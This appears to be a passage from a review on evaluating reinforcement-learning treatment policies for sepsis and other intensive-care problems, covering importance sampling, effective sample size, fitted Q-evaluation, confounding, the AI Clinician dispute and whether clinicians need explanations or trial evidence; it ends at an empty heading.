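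Researchers usually prefer weighted importance sampling because its estimates can't fall outside the range of observed outcomes, but it is biased. If the data contain only one patient, the importance weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's outcome. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a weighted estimate from a single patient measures the behaviour policy, which is the one the clinicians followed, and that the estimate shifts towards the target policy as patients are added. A plausible estimate may therefore partly reflect how well the clinicians did.

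The *effective sample size* indicates how much data an estimate really uses:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, this is the number of patients. In the example it is 36 / 23.94, or 1.5 patients out of four. If the man with pneumonia had died, the weighted estimate would have been −90 instead of 70.

### How few patients decide the estimate

Most learned policies recommend a single dose in each state, so any patient who ever received a different dose gets a weight of zero. If clinicians pick the policy's action half the time, one patient in 32 will match the policy over five decisions, and one in 262,144 will match it over 18 decisions, which is 72 hours in four-hour steps. The AI Clinician's test data had 79,073 admissions. If each had involved 18 decisions, we would expect 0.3 complete matches.

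Researchers can soften the policy to avoid so many zero weights. Sun and Tang evaluated a version of each policy that follows the recommendation with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses as clinicians would. With ε at 0.1, and clinicians again agreeing half the time, each match multiplies a patient's weight by 1.9 and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. Over 18 decisions, the effective sample size is still only about one for every 43,000 patients. The softened policy also differs slightly from the proposed one, since it imitates clinicians a tenth of the time.

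Real records contain shorter stays and less even choices, but the results are similar. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, and on average only 25 of them had a weight above zero. They call this count the effective sample size, though the formula above can only give the same number or a smaller one. These 25 patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because shorter stays include fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's. The evidence about three days of sepsis treatment therefore came largely from patients who received about 15 hours of it.

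More patients counted toward the estimate for a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action, but still only 167 of the 3,855. In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues ask readers of such studies, "How big was that big data, really?"

More recent studies have had the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee, 2026) evaluated a sepsis policy built on a language model and reported an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. These results came after Lee had limited the effect of any single decision on a weight to a factor of 20, a limit that applied to 47% of the decisions. For a more conventional learned policy in the same study, one patient carried practically all the weight.

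The effective sample size can be small even when each patient's treatment involves few decisions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, with two decisions per patient and six possible treatments. The effective sample size was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94. Clinicians gave the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest, so even a large registry may contain few patients whose records help evaluate a policy that favours an uncommon treatment.

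Intermediate rewards help somewhat. Jiang and Li describe step-wise importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the decisions made before it. An insulin policy that earns a score every hour can benefit a good deal, because the early scores only require a patient's treatment to match the policy for the first few decisions. A sepsis policy whose only reward is survival gains nothing, since that reward comes after the last decision.

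### Why doing nothing can look best

Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Under a form of weighted importance sampling, it appeared to outperform clinicians, a random policy and the learned policy. The only patients with non-zero weights were those who had received neither treatment, and most of them were less sick to begin with. In principle the weights should correct for this. Clinicians rarely leave very sick patients untreated, so any such patient would get an enormous weight. But if the records contain no such patient, the weights can't make this correction, and the estimate is based on people who hardly needed treatment.

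Some papers support a policy with a simpler chart, which plots mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve is often U-shaped with its lowest point at zero, which seems to show that patients do best when doctors agree with the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found U-shaped curves for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment at all, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

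Part of the cause is that sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with distance from a recommendation of zero. The rest comes from how researchers group doses. The learned policy and the random one chose among bands that each held a quarter of the recorded non-zero doses. Most of those doses were small and a few were very large, so on the chart's scale the typical dose in every band but the top one is close to zero. For most patients, then, the distance from the recommended dose nearly equals the dose they received.

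The AI Clinician's developers grouped doses in the same way and also found that mortality was lowest near the recommended dose. Their curve may not be an artefact, but it is hardly evidence for the policy unless the curves for random doses and no treatment look different.

### The clinicians' probabilities are estimates too

Every weight has the behaviour policy's probabilities in its denominator, and in hospital data those probabilities are estimates. If clinicians choose a dose half the time but the estimated probability is 44%, the ratio for that decision is 14% too large. The same error at 15 decisions in a row makes the weight almost seven times as large as it should be.

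Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, tested this in a simple 15-step simulation where they knew the true behaviour policy. An average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could make the estimated value wrong by more than 50%. They then compared four ways of modelling clinicians' choices in sepsis records. A neural network was least accurate for the sickest patients, for whom there were fewest examples. A method that looks up similar past patients was closest to the reference at every level of severity, but it had an advantage because the reference also came from similar patients.

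In their other, fairer test, they divided the patients in two, treated clinical practice in one half as the target policy, and estimated its value from the other half. They could then check the estimate against the real outcomes of the patients treated under the target policy. When the two halves differed in how often patients received vasopressors, the mean squared error was 2.04 with the similar-patient method and 4.65 with the neural network.

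The behaviour model also affects the effective sample size, but choosing the model that gives the largest one would be a mistake. If a poor model happened to give the same probabilities as the target policy, every weight would equal one, and the effective sample size would be the size of the whole dataset.

Capping the weights has a similar drawback. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied a standard check from medical statistics to sepsis records of up to 18 steps. If the weights are right, groups of patients who received different treatments should look alike after weighting. In the test data, uncapped weights made the groups more alike for only about the first two steps, or four when fluids were the only treatment. Some calculations produced numbers outside the range the computer could store.

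Spear and colleagues show that the apparent benefit of capping weights over the whole course was largely an illusion. Over a long course, every patient reaches the cap, so all the weights become equal and the analysis reverts to the unweighted records. The kind of averaging used in weighted importance sampling had much the same effect. An adequate effective sample size after capping may therefore be weak evidence that the estimate reflects the target policy.

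### Using a fitted model instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids multiplying ratios. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced it in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* as a variant of the Q-learning procedure that produces policies. It differs mainly in using the target policy's next action instead of the action with the highest value, so the program repeatedly fits the model to r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) for all recorded steps. The estimated value of the policy is the average Q-value of its first action over patients' starting states. Because the method learns from single steps, a patient whose doctor disagreed with the policy at noon still contributes information about the rest of the day.

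Fitted Q-evaluation needs two assumptions. The records must cover the states and doses the policy would lead to, and the model must be flexible enough to represent the values at each round of fitting. Le and colleagues prove an error bound in which any error from imperfect fit is multiplied by √γ/(1 − γ)^1.5. This factor is about 995 for a discount of 0.99, as in the AI Clinician, and about 4 for the discount of 0.67 in the insulin policy GLUCOSE. These are worst cases, but small errors clearly matter more when the discount gives more weight to later outcomes. Jiang and Li add that the bias of such fitted models is generally hard to quantify from the data, so the method can give a narrow confidence interval around a wrong answer.

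Fitted Q-evaluation does seem to be good at choosing between policies. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared several evaluation methods on the problem of treating sepsis, and fitted Q-evaluation was consistently the best at ranking candidate policies, though it took a lot of computation. It is also much safer than using the Q-values from the policy's own training, which favour whatever the policy overestimates. In about 450 training runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that using those Q-values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as fitted Q-evaluation did. Rhee criticises three highly cited papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, for not confirming their results with fitted Q-evaluation. This is a little unfair to the AI Clinician paper, which came out before Le and colleagues proposed the method.

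*Doubly robust* estimators combine a fitted model with importance weights. For a single decision, the estimate from one patient is

V̂(s) + w × (r − Q̂(s, a))

where V̂(s) is the model's prediction under the target policy, Q̂(s, a) is its prediction for the dose the patient actually received, and w is the ratio for that decision. Suppose the model predicts 40 under the policy. If the patient does 10 points better than predicted for the dose he received, and his weight is 2, the estimate rises to 60. For a longer course, the same correction applies at each step. Thomas and Brunskill explain the name: the estimate will tend to be good if either the model is accurate or the behaviour policy is known. If both are wrong, there is no such protection. Jiang and Li also require that the patients used for the evaluation played no part in learning the policy.

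The correction still depends on the weights, so when few patients have any weight, the estimate stays close to the model's prediction. Gottesman and colleagues found that their models' estimates were too high. About 21% of their patients died and the average stay was 13 steps, so with their discount of 0.95 the clinicians' policy should be worth about 30. A value of 51 would mean that nobody died, yet a model-based estimate could be as high as 70. Some of this overestimation carried over into their doubly robust estimates, in which the learned policy appeared better than the clinicians'. The advantage disappeared when they used weights alone.

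None of these methods can correct for a cause of both treatment and outcome that the records leave out.

### When two estimators disagree

Using more than one method is worthwhile because the methods fail in different ways. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* did this for a policy that doses a sedative in intensive care.

| Patients | Method | Learned policy | Clinicians | Effective sample size |
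|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,531 admissions, internal test | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.390 | −0.051 | – |
| 2,531 admissions, internal test | Weighted importance sampling | −0.475 | 0.283 | 3.33 |
| 274 admissions, external test | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.186 | −0.436 | – |
| 274 admissions, external test | Weighted importance sampling | 0.923 | −0.251 | 8.00 |

In the internal data, fitted Q-evaluation favoured the policy, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap, but importance sampling favoured the clinicians. The importance sampling result is weak evidence against the policy because its interval, from −3.197 to 1.222, included both the clinicians' value and the fitted Q-evaluation estimate. Importance sampling therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the claimed benefit.

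The clinicians' column may be more informative. The value of what clinicians did is easy to estimate, because their weights are all close to one and the value is roughly their average recorded outcome. Importance sampling should therefore be about right at 0.283, with an interval from 0.249 to 0.313. Fitted Q-evaluation gave −0.051 for them. If both figures are on the same scale, its estimate was 0.334 too low, which is three-quarters of the advantage it found for the policy. Its estimate for the policy may also be too low, in which case the comparison could still hold. Still, any study can check its method's estimate for clinicians against their average recorded outcome, and if the two differ widely, the method's estimate for the policy deserves less trust.

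### What to disclose

An evidence explanation for a treatment policy should start with the policy's estimated value and confidence interval from at least two kinds of estimator, including any unfavourable results. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes an "evidence card" with this information, plus the effective sample size, the distance between the policy and clinicians' behaviour, and the share of decisions without reliable support in the records. It also proposes that researchers document the policies they rejected, since the best of several hundred candidates may owe part of its score to luck.

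Reports of an effective sample size should state which formula produced it, whether anyone capped the weights or softened the policy first, and how much it changes with another reasonable behaviour model. They should also describe the heavily weighted patients. An intensive-care doctor would learn more from "Twenty-five patients, most of whom left within a day" than from a confidence interval, and specialists can review the records of so few patients. The effective sample size is less directly relevant when the claim rests on fitted Q-evaluation. As Lee points out, it isn't the number of patients used to fit the model. For such claims, readers need to know how often the recorded doses matched the recommended ones in similar states, and whether the method recovered the clinicians' known result.

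Researchers should also run the same estimators on random doses and on no treatment. This takes little work, and a doctor needs no statistics to see the problem if a policy of withholding all fluids and vasopressors scores better than her own department.

All this describes the policy's average value, but the evidence is usually much thinner for some patients than for others. If hardly anyone in the man's condition received the recommended dose of norepinephrine, his doctor should know that, even if the overall estimate is sound. *The Evidence Ladder* notes that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of software for patients on mechanical heart support, recommends that a policy abstain in such cases, but acknowledges that nobody has tested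 this requirement in that field.

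## Confounding, modelling choices and weak comparisons

An estimate has unmeasured confounding when the records leave out a cause of both treatment and outcome. Adding patients makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the resulting bias.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose 1,000 past patients had measurements that put them in the same state as the man with pneumonia. Of these, 400 also had cold, mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that doctors noticed at the bedside but nobody entered in the database. Doctors raised the norepinephrine dose for most of these 400 and for few of the others.

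| Patients | Deaths with more norepinephrine | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin (400) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| No mottling (600) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
| All (1,000) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 135 of 600 (22.5%) |

The drug lowers mortality in both groups, but the algorithm can learn only from the bottom row, where patients who got more of the drug died nearly twice as often. With 100 points for survival and −100 for death, the estimated value is 20 for raising the dose and 55 for leaving it unchanged. The learned policy therefore does not raise the dose for any patient in this state.

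If doctors had followed that policy, 330 of the 1,000 patients would have died, compared with 295 under their actual treatment. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates mortality under the policy at 22.5%, the death rate among the 600 patients whose treatment matched it. Those patients all have equal weights, so the effective sample size is an ample 600. The policy appears to prevent 70 deaths per 1,000 patients, when it would cause 35 more. A fitted model gives the same wrong estimate because it uses the same inputs. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the 95% confidence interval for mortality under the policy would be about 22.2% to 22.8%, but the true figure would still be 33%.

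Keeping the policy close to practice and using conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that are rare in the records, both address the overestimation of treatments that few patients received. Neither method helps here, because doctors made the recommended choice 60% of the time.

The two problems can also occur together. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) recounts a suggestion from 2019 that Q-learning may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. The doses that doctors usually give these patients have consistently low rewards, while rarer doses may have high but noisy estimated values. Conservative learning can lower the noisy values, but it can't correct the low values of the usual doses if they are low because the patients were already dying.

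### The dispute over the AI Clinician

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known critique of a learned treatment policy. It starts from a result in the original AI Clinician paper, where a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians did in most of the 500 versions of the model. Jeter and colleagues found it hard to believe that leaving septic patients untreated could be better on average.

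Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the method using 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, with time steps of one hour instead of four. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to 30% mortality. However, when they plotted its recommendations for one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours when his mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg.

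Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that one patient, treated by a different model built from a different group of patients, can't show how the AI Clinician behaves. They also pointed out that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and thought that external factors probably explained this. That is plausible, but it describes unmeasured confounding. The doctors presumably had a reason that the database doesn't contain, and an algorithm would learn from those hours as if there were no such reason. Komorowski and colleagues did not suggest that their own data were free of such patients.

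They attributed the no-drug policy's high score to the bias towards healthier patients that Gottesman and colleagues had also found. They argued that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician didn't get its score simply by withholding drugs, but not that the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were as sick as those whose treatment didn't.

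They also defended the model's accuracy by simulating 2.5 million courses of illness under the clinicians' policy, starting from random initial states. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average length was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' treatment, but weak evidence of its accuracy for other treatments. A model fitted to the bottom row of the table above would reproduce the doctors' mortality of 29.5% exactly and still be wrong about norepinephrine.

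The last major disagreement was about the external dataset. Jeter and colleagues objected that only 2.3% of its 3.3 million patients reached the final analysis, and that giving as much as 1.2 litres less fluid than the policy recommended made no apparent difference to mortality there but nearly doubled it in the Boston data. Komorowski and colleagues answered that they had excluded hospitals with unreliable records before the analysis, having found more than 10,000 free-text labels for norepinephrine alone. They also said that the Boston test set was small and its mortality curve noisy, and that the curves average each patient's dose differences, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counts as perfect agreement.

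An external dataset can show whether a result depends on one hospital's practices. But doctors in most hospitals give more vasopressor to patients who look worse. If both datasets omit how patients look, the same error will recur and the external test will seem to confirm the original result.

Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was not ready for clinical use and said it could have learned some incorrect decisions.

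### Reasonable choices that change the dose

Jeter and colleagues objected more specifically that a patient's blood pressure can collapse, prompt a doctor to start a vasopressor and recover, all within one four-hour step. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and the algorithm may learn that patients with normal pressure should get the drug. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model rapid changes.

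In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues dealt with this problem by ending a step whenever a treatment began, so that later measurements couldn't count as reasons for it. They mainly wanted to find out how much a sepsis policy depends on its developers' choices. They trained a deep Q-learning policy on records from 7,956 patients, then changed one choice at a time and compared the recommended doses. The table gives results for one-hour steps.

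| Version of the policy | Share of steps with any vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | 16% |
| Baseline policy | 60% |
| Different network for summarising the patient's history (GRU instead of LSTM) | 77% |
| Past treatments left out of the state | 100% |
| Baseline retrained from five random starting points | 52% to 73% |

Lu and colleagues had no medical or statistical grounds for preferring one type of network to the other. The random starting points have no medical meaning, so they are even harder to defend as a reason for a dose. The retrained policies made different recommendations but had similar estimated values, so off-policy evaluation gave no basis for choosing among them.

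The effect of leaving out past treatments is easier to explain. A patient who has already had a lot of fluid is less likely to benefit from more, and doctors are less likely to give it. If the state omits the earlier fluid, more treatment looks better than it is. Developers can correct this by adding the earlier fluid to the state, since it is in the database. According to Lu and colleagues, all three earlier deep Q-learning studies of sepsis had left it out.

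The choice of reward and time step also affected the learned policies. Rewards based on longer-term outcomes produced more aggressive treatment and greater variation between training runs, and one version gave the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. When Lu and colleagues changed from one-hour to four-hour steps, the share of steps in which the policy gave fluid rose from 32% to 68%. Some increase is expected because a longer step is more likely to include some fluid under any policy, but the doctors' share rose only from 40% to 49%.

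Perhaps the most worrying result was that the learned policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with low organ-failure scores, but rarely gave the sickest patients the maximum doses of both treatments that doctors commonly gave them. Lu and colleagues suggest that the policies may not have adjusted properly for severity. We would expect the pattern in the sickest patients if the treatments looked harmful because doctors gave them to people who were likely to die.

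Five years later, Sun and Tang made a more controlled comparison of time steps. They used the same 18,377 intensive-care stays for every step length and tested each policy on data divided into one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps. They trained two sets of policies. One set estimated the clinicians' behaviour with a fixed model based on similar past patients, and the other used a neural network. The first set was more stable. Its estimated values fell below the clinicians' in 7 of 32 results, compared with 12 of 32 for the second set.

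Their preference for one-hour and two-hour steps is reasonable, but the differences are small. The clinicians' value was 94.09, which here is the percentage of patients who survived. For the more stable set, the importance-sampling confidence interval included that figure in 15 of 16 tests. With four-hour test data, for example, the two-hour policy scored 94.87, with an interval from 92.65 to 96.80. Sun and Tang also excluded rarely used actions during training, but the resulting policies still distributed doses very differently from clinicians. Requiring some precedent for each dose evidently doesn't make the whole course of treatment resemble ordinary care.

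For policies this sensitive, Lu and colleagues propose looking for situations in which versions built with different reasonable choices all recommend the same treatment. Specialists could then judge those recommendations, and epidemiologists could study them with more stable methods. This would remove advice that depends on a random starting point, but versions trained on the same confounded records can all make the same mistake.

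### When random doses score well

Comparing a learned policy only with clinicians doesn't show whether almost any policy would have seemed better. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Position*, using sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They ran 17,550 evaluations, comparing ten policies on nine measures, with three rewards and five random seeds, in the full test set and 12 subgroups. Five policies were deliberately naive, including random doses, no drugs and maximum doses for everyone. Another imitated doctors by supervised learning, without any reward.

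The results below use a reward based on an early-warning score and death. Higher values (closer to zero) are better, and the clinicians' recorded average was −4.39. The last column shows agreement with doctors' doses, from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
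| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 | 0.23 |

Random doses scored better than both clinicians and conservative Q-learning under weighted importance sampling. Every policy, including one that gave everyone maximum doses of both drugs, scored better than clinicians under the doubly robust estimator. Someone who reported only the deep Q-learning results could have claimed a large improvement over clinicians under both estimators. The conservative policy agreed with clinicians far more often, as its designers intended, but these estimates can't establish whether it was better for patients.

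The method that ranked first most often also depended on the reward. It was deep Q-learning with the early-warning reward and conservative Q-learning with a reward for survival alone. With a reward based on organ failure, imitating doctors ranked first more often than any reinforcement learning method.

Luo and colleagues also report some evidence for reinforcement learning. In patients whose risk scores fell quickly and fluctuated a lot, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 under weighted importance sampling, against −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for clinicians. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular groups. It may, but this was one of 12 subgroups, and random doses also scored better than the clinicians there, at −3.14.

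Luo's later thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), again recommends comparing learned policies with supervised learning and simple rules. It also describes insulin policies for intensive care that performed about as well as clinicians, a more modest claim than most in this field.

Simple baselines can expose an unreliable estimator, but they can't rule out confounding. In the norepinephrine example, choosing at random between raising the dose and leaving it alone would have an estimated mortality of 31.25%, compared with 29.5% for the doctors and 22.5% for the learned policy. This ranking looks sensible even though more patients would die under the learned policy than under the doctors' care.

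### Checks for confounding

In the sepsis records, weighting improved covariate balance, the similarity between treatment groups, for only about two steps. Spear and colleagues give two possible explanations. The studies may have confounding or a poor model of doctors' choices, or the balance check may be too noisy over long courses of treatment. They conclude that in either case nobody can call the existing studies statistically robust.

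Weighting worked somewhat better with shorter records and fewer treatments. When Spear and colleagues considered only fluids and cut the records to five steps, weighting improved balance at all five. With both fluids and vasopressors, it improved balance at three steps at most, whatever the length of the records. This favours policies for narrow decisions over short periods, although a policy that covers only fluids in the first 20 hours has a much smaller scope than the AI Clinician.

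Spear and colleagues also present balance as a test for hidden confounding. This seems too generous, because researchers can only compare recorded characteristics. In the norepinephrine example, the two treatment groups have the same recorded state, so they would pass the test. Passing is therefore only weak reassurance, although failing is a good reason to distrust an estimate.

Rhee looked for confounding in the reward. In the study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, the reward came mainly from patients' disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Much of that disability depends on the initial severity of the stroke. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for the difference between actual and predicted disability.

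| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Both parts adjusted for baseline severity | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Same, adjusted for baseline severity | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

One point on the disability scale is worth about 0.167, so even the gain of 0.0101 was about 6% of a point. With tens of thousands of patients, a gain too small for any patient to notice can have a very low P value. Conservative Q-learning, which produced the policy, evidently didn't prevent the misleading result.

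The adjustment shouldn't change the gain if the estimator is working properly. A patient's predicted outcome is fixed before treatment, so subtracting it lowers the value of the learned policy and of the doctors' treatment by the same amount. The large changes therefore suggest that the fitted models counted differences in severity as effects of treatment. The one-year comparison is better evidence of this, because in the three-month comparison Rhee's adjusted reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which may account for some of the fall.

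Rhee acknowledges that the adjustment may have removed up to about 27% of a real treatment effect, but even allowing for this, the gain is less than 0.03 of a point. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat strokes for any of the treatments compared. The study covers hospitals where most care already follows guidelines, so it doesn't show that learned policies can't help elsewhere. The method also can't adjust for severity that the records don't capture. In the norepinephrine example, all 1,000 patients have the same predicted risk, so subtracting it would leave the learned policy unchanged.

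Researchers can instead ask how strong a missing cause would have to be to explain a result. The E-value expresses this strength as a risk ratio. In the norepinephrine example it is about 3, so a missing cause could account for the drug's apparent harm if it were three times as common in one treatment group and tripled the risk of death. Mottled skin was 4.5 times as common among patients who got more norepinephrine, and it raised the risk of death four- or fivefold. A doctor who knew about mottling could therefore see that the result was unreliable. The E-value doesn't correct the estimate, and it is only useful if someone can judge which missing causes are plausible.

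Rhee's gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest that only an extremely strong missing cause could explain it. Rhee rightly points out that the E-value concerns causes missing from the records, whereas severity was recorded and had entered the estimate through the reward. The E-value is also doubtful because of how Rhee calculated it, which was to divide the gain by a measure of its standard error and convert the result to a risk ratio. An E-value calculated this way rises as the estimate becomes more precise, even when the gain is tiny.

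### A good reason for a bad recommendation

Suppose the software advises the man's doctor not to raise his norepinephrine, on the grounds that his blood pressure has reached 66 mm Hg and his lactate is falling. Both facts are correct, and she might well give the same reason. But the recommendation depends on comparing 40% mortality with 22.5%, and she can't tell from his blood pressure or lactate that the comparison was unfair.

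A summary of the whole policy can be just as reassuring. Jeter and colleagues imagine a policy that follows doctors except in patients with many other illnesses, from whom it withdraws treatment. A ranking of the factors that distinguish this policy from the doctors' practice would put those illnesses at the top. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this is exactly the information they wanted from such a ranking, and it could alert a doctor who then looked at what the policy does. But it is sensible for a treatment policy to consider other illnesses, so a doctor who saw only the ranking might approve the policy.

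An explanation would be more useful here if it also listed what the policy doesn't take into account. If the man's doctor sees that his skin is mottled and that the state contains nothing about skin, she has a specific reason to doubt the advice. She still can't work out the right dose from that, because the records don't contain the information needed to compare mottled patients with each other.

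## Whether clinicians are owed reasons or trial evidence

An explanation could show the man's doctor that the software ignores his skin, but not whether more norepinephrine would help him. A randomised trial could show whether patients do better when doctors use the software, even if nobody can explain its recommendations. Researchers disagree about which of these a clinician should have before she acts on the software's advice, and some think it shouldn't recommend treatments at all.

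### The case for tested benefit

Some argue that if medicine accepts drugs and devices because they work, even when their users can't fully explain them, it should accept software on the same terms. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still can't fully explain lithium's effect on mood. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) adds paracetamol and magnetic resonance imaging, which many clinicians use without fully understanding.

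Someone who asks only for a plausible reason can also approve a bad treatment. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Many had also expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, those who took them had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

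*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes a related argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021): explanations can be useful for describing a model's general behaviour, but not for justifying a single decision. Users often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Even a perfect account of how a model reached its output doesn't show that they should accept it. Later evidence gives this argument some support. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

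In a 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi proposed using explanations to audit models for bias and telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong. For a treatment policy, one warning sign is a recommended dose with little precedent in the records.

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between explanation and trials a false dichotomy, since thorough evaluation should happen anyway. They also think a learned policy is more like a radiography machine than a drug. Hospitals let only specialists operate these machines, because they can fail in ways that the user has to control. A policy's advice can similarly go wrong when a measurement is wrong or a patient is unusual. Unlike a drug, a policy can also change when it is retrained. Lu and colleagues retrained a sepsis policy and got different doses, so a trial of one version might be weak evidence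 about the next.

Cinà and colleagues also argue that individual explanations work better for patient records than for images, because a glucose level has a clear meaning and a highlighted patch of pixels may not. The argument holds for errors in the inputs. If the software lists a lactate of 9 as its main reason and the laboratory has since corrected the result to 1.9, the doctor can discard the advice. But Cinà and colleagues accept that explanation techniques generally provide no evidence about treatment effects.

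### How much trial evidence exists

The comparison with aspirin supports a treatment policy only if someone has tested the policy as thoroughly as a drug. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* divides the necessary work into six stages, or rungs. The last column of the table applies them to a sepsis policy.

| Rung | Question | For a sepsis policy |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem match the clinical one? | Clinicians review the state, doses and reward |
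| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Researchers look for missing causes and rarely used doses |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates, compared with simple rules |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Other rewards, hospitals and patient groups |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in actual care? | Silent running on live data, then a controlled trial |
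| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Monitoring of outcomes, overrides and changes in practice |

Most published policies for sepsis and ventilation have reached the third rung, and some have attempted the fourth. RL-DITR, the insulin policy, reached the fifth, but only in a small uncontrolled trial. *The Evidence Ladder* describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". It also argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require stronger evidence, so a vasopressor would need stronger evidence than a reminder to exercise.

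According to *The Evidence Ladder*, the higher rungs depend on the lower ones and don't replace them. This is clearly true of formulation, since a trial showing that a policy raises blood pressure would mean little if patients didn't live longer. It is less true of identification and estimation. Random assignment tends to balance hidden causes such as mottled skin between the groups, so a good trial could show that a policy works even if the policy was learned from badly confounded records. Analyzing past records matters mainly for deciding whether it is reasonable to try the policy on patients.

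Trials of other software in intensive care give some idea of what to expect. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, searched for randomised trials up to November 2025 and found five of AI and five of other computerised decision support, with about 100,000 patients across the ten. Eight trials reported improvement in at least one measure of process, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was deteriorating or how closely they followed a protocol, but only two reported lower mortality.

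Those two trials tested a sepsis prediction model and an early-warning system. Both alert staff to a patient in danger but leave treatment decisions to them, so their success is only indirect evidence for software that chooses a dose. The eight improvements in process are even weaker evidence. Munoz and colleagues also found that the reports often omitted which version of the algorithm the trial had used and how clinicians interacted with it. Without those details, a hospital that buys a later version can't be sure the trial's result applies to that version.

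Trials are slow and expensive, as Cinà and colleagues point out, but larger benefits take fewer patients to detect, so developers who claim large improvements have a weaker excuse for not testing them. The AI Clinician's estimated values correspond to a fall in mortality from about 22% to about 8%. If that were the true effect, a trial of about 200 patients would have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting half that benefit would take fewer than 1,000 patients, while detecting a fall from 22% to 20%, which would still be valuable, would take about 13,000.

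A trial would also test how clinicians use the algorithm. They may accept, modify, delay or ignore each recommendation, so *The Evidence Ladder* treats the clinicians and the software as a joint policy. Suppose experienced specialists reject a sepsis policy's worst advice and their patients do well. A hospital where junior doctors follow all of its advice overnight might get a different result. Anything the software shows doctors to help them decide when to reject its advice, including an explanation, is therefore part of the treatment on trial.

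### Policies that doctors can read

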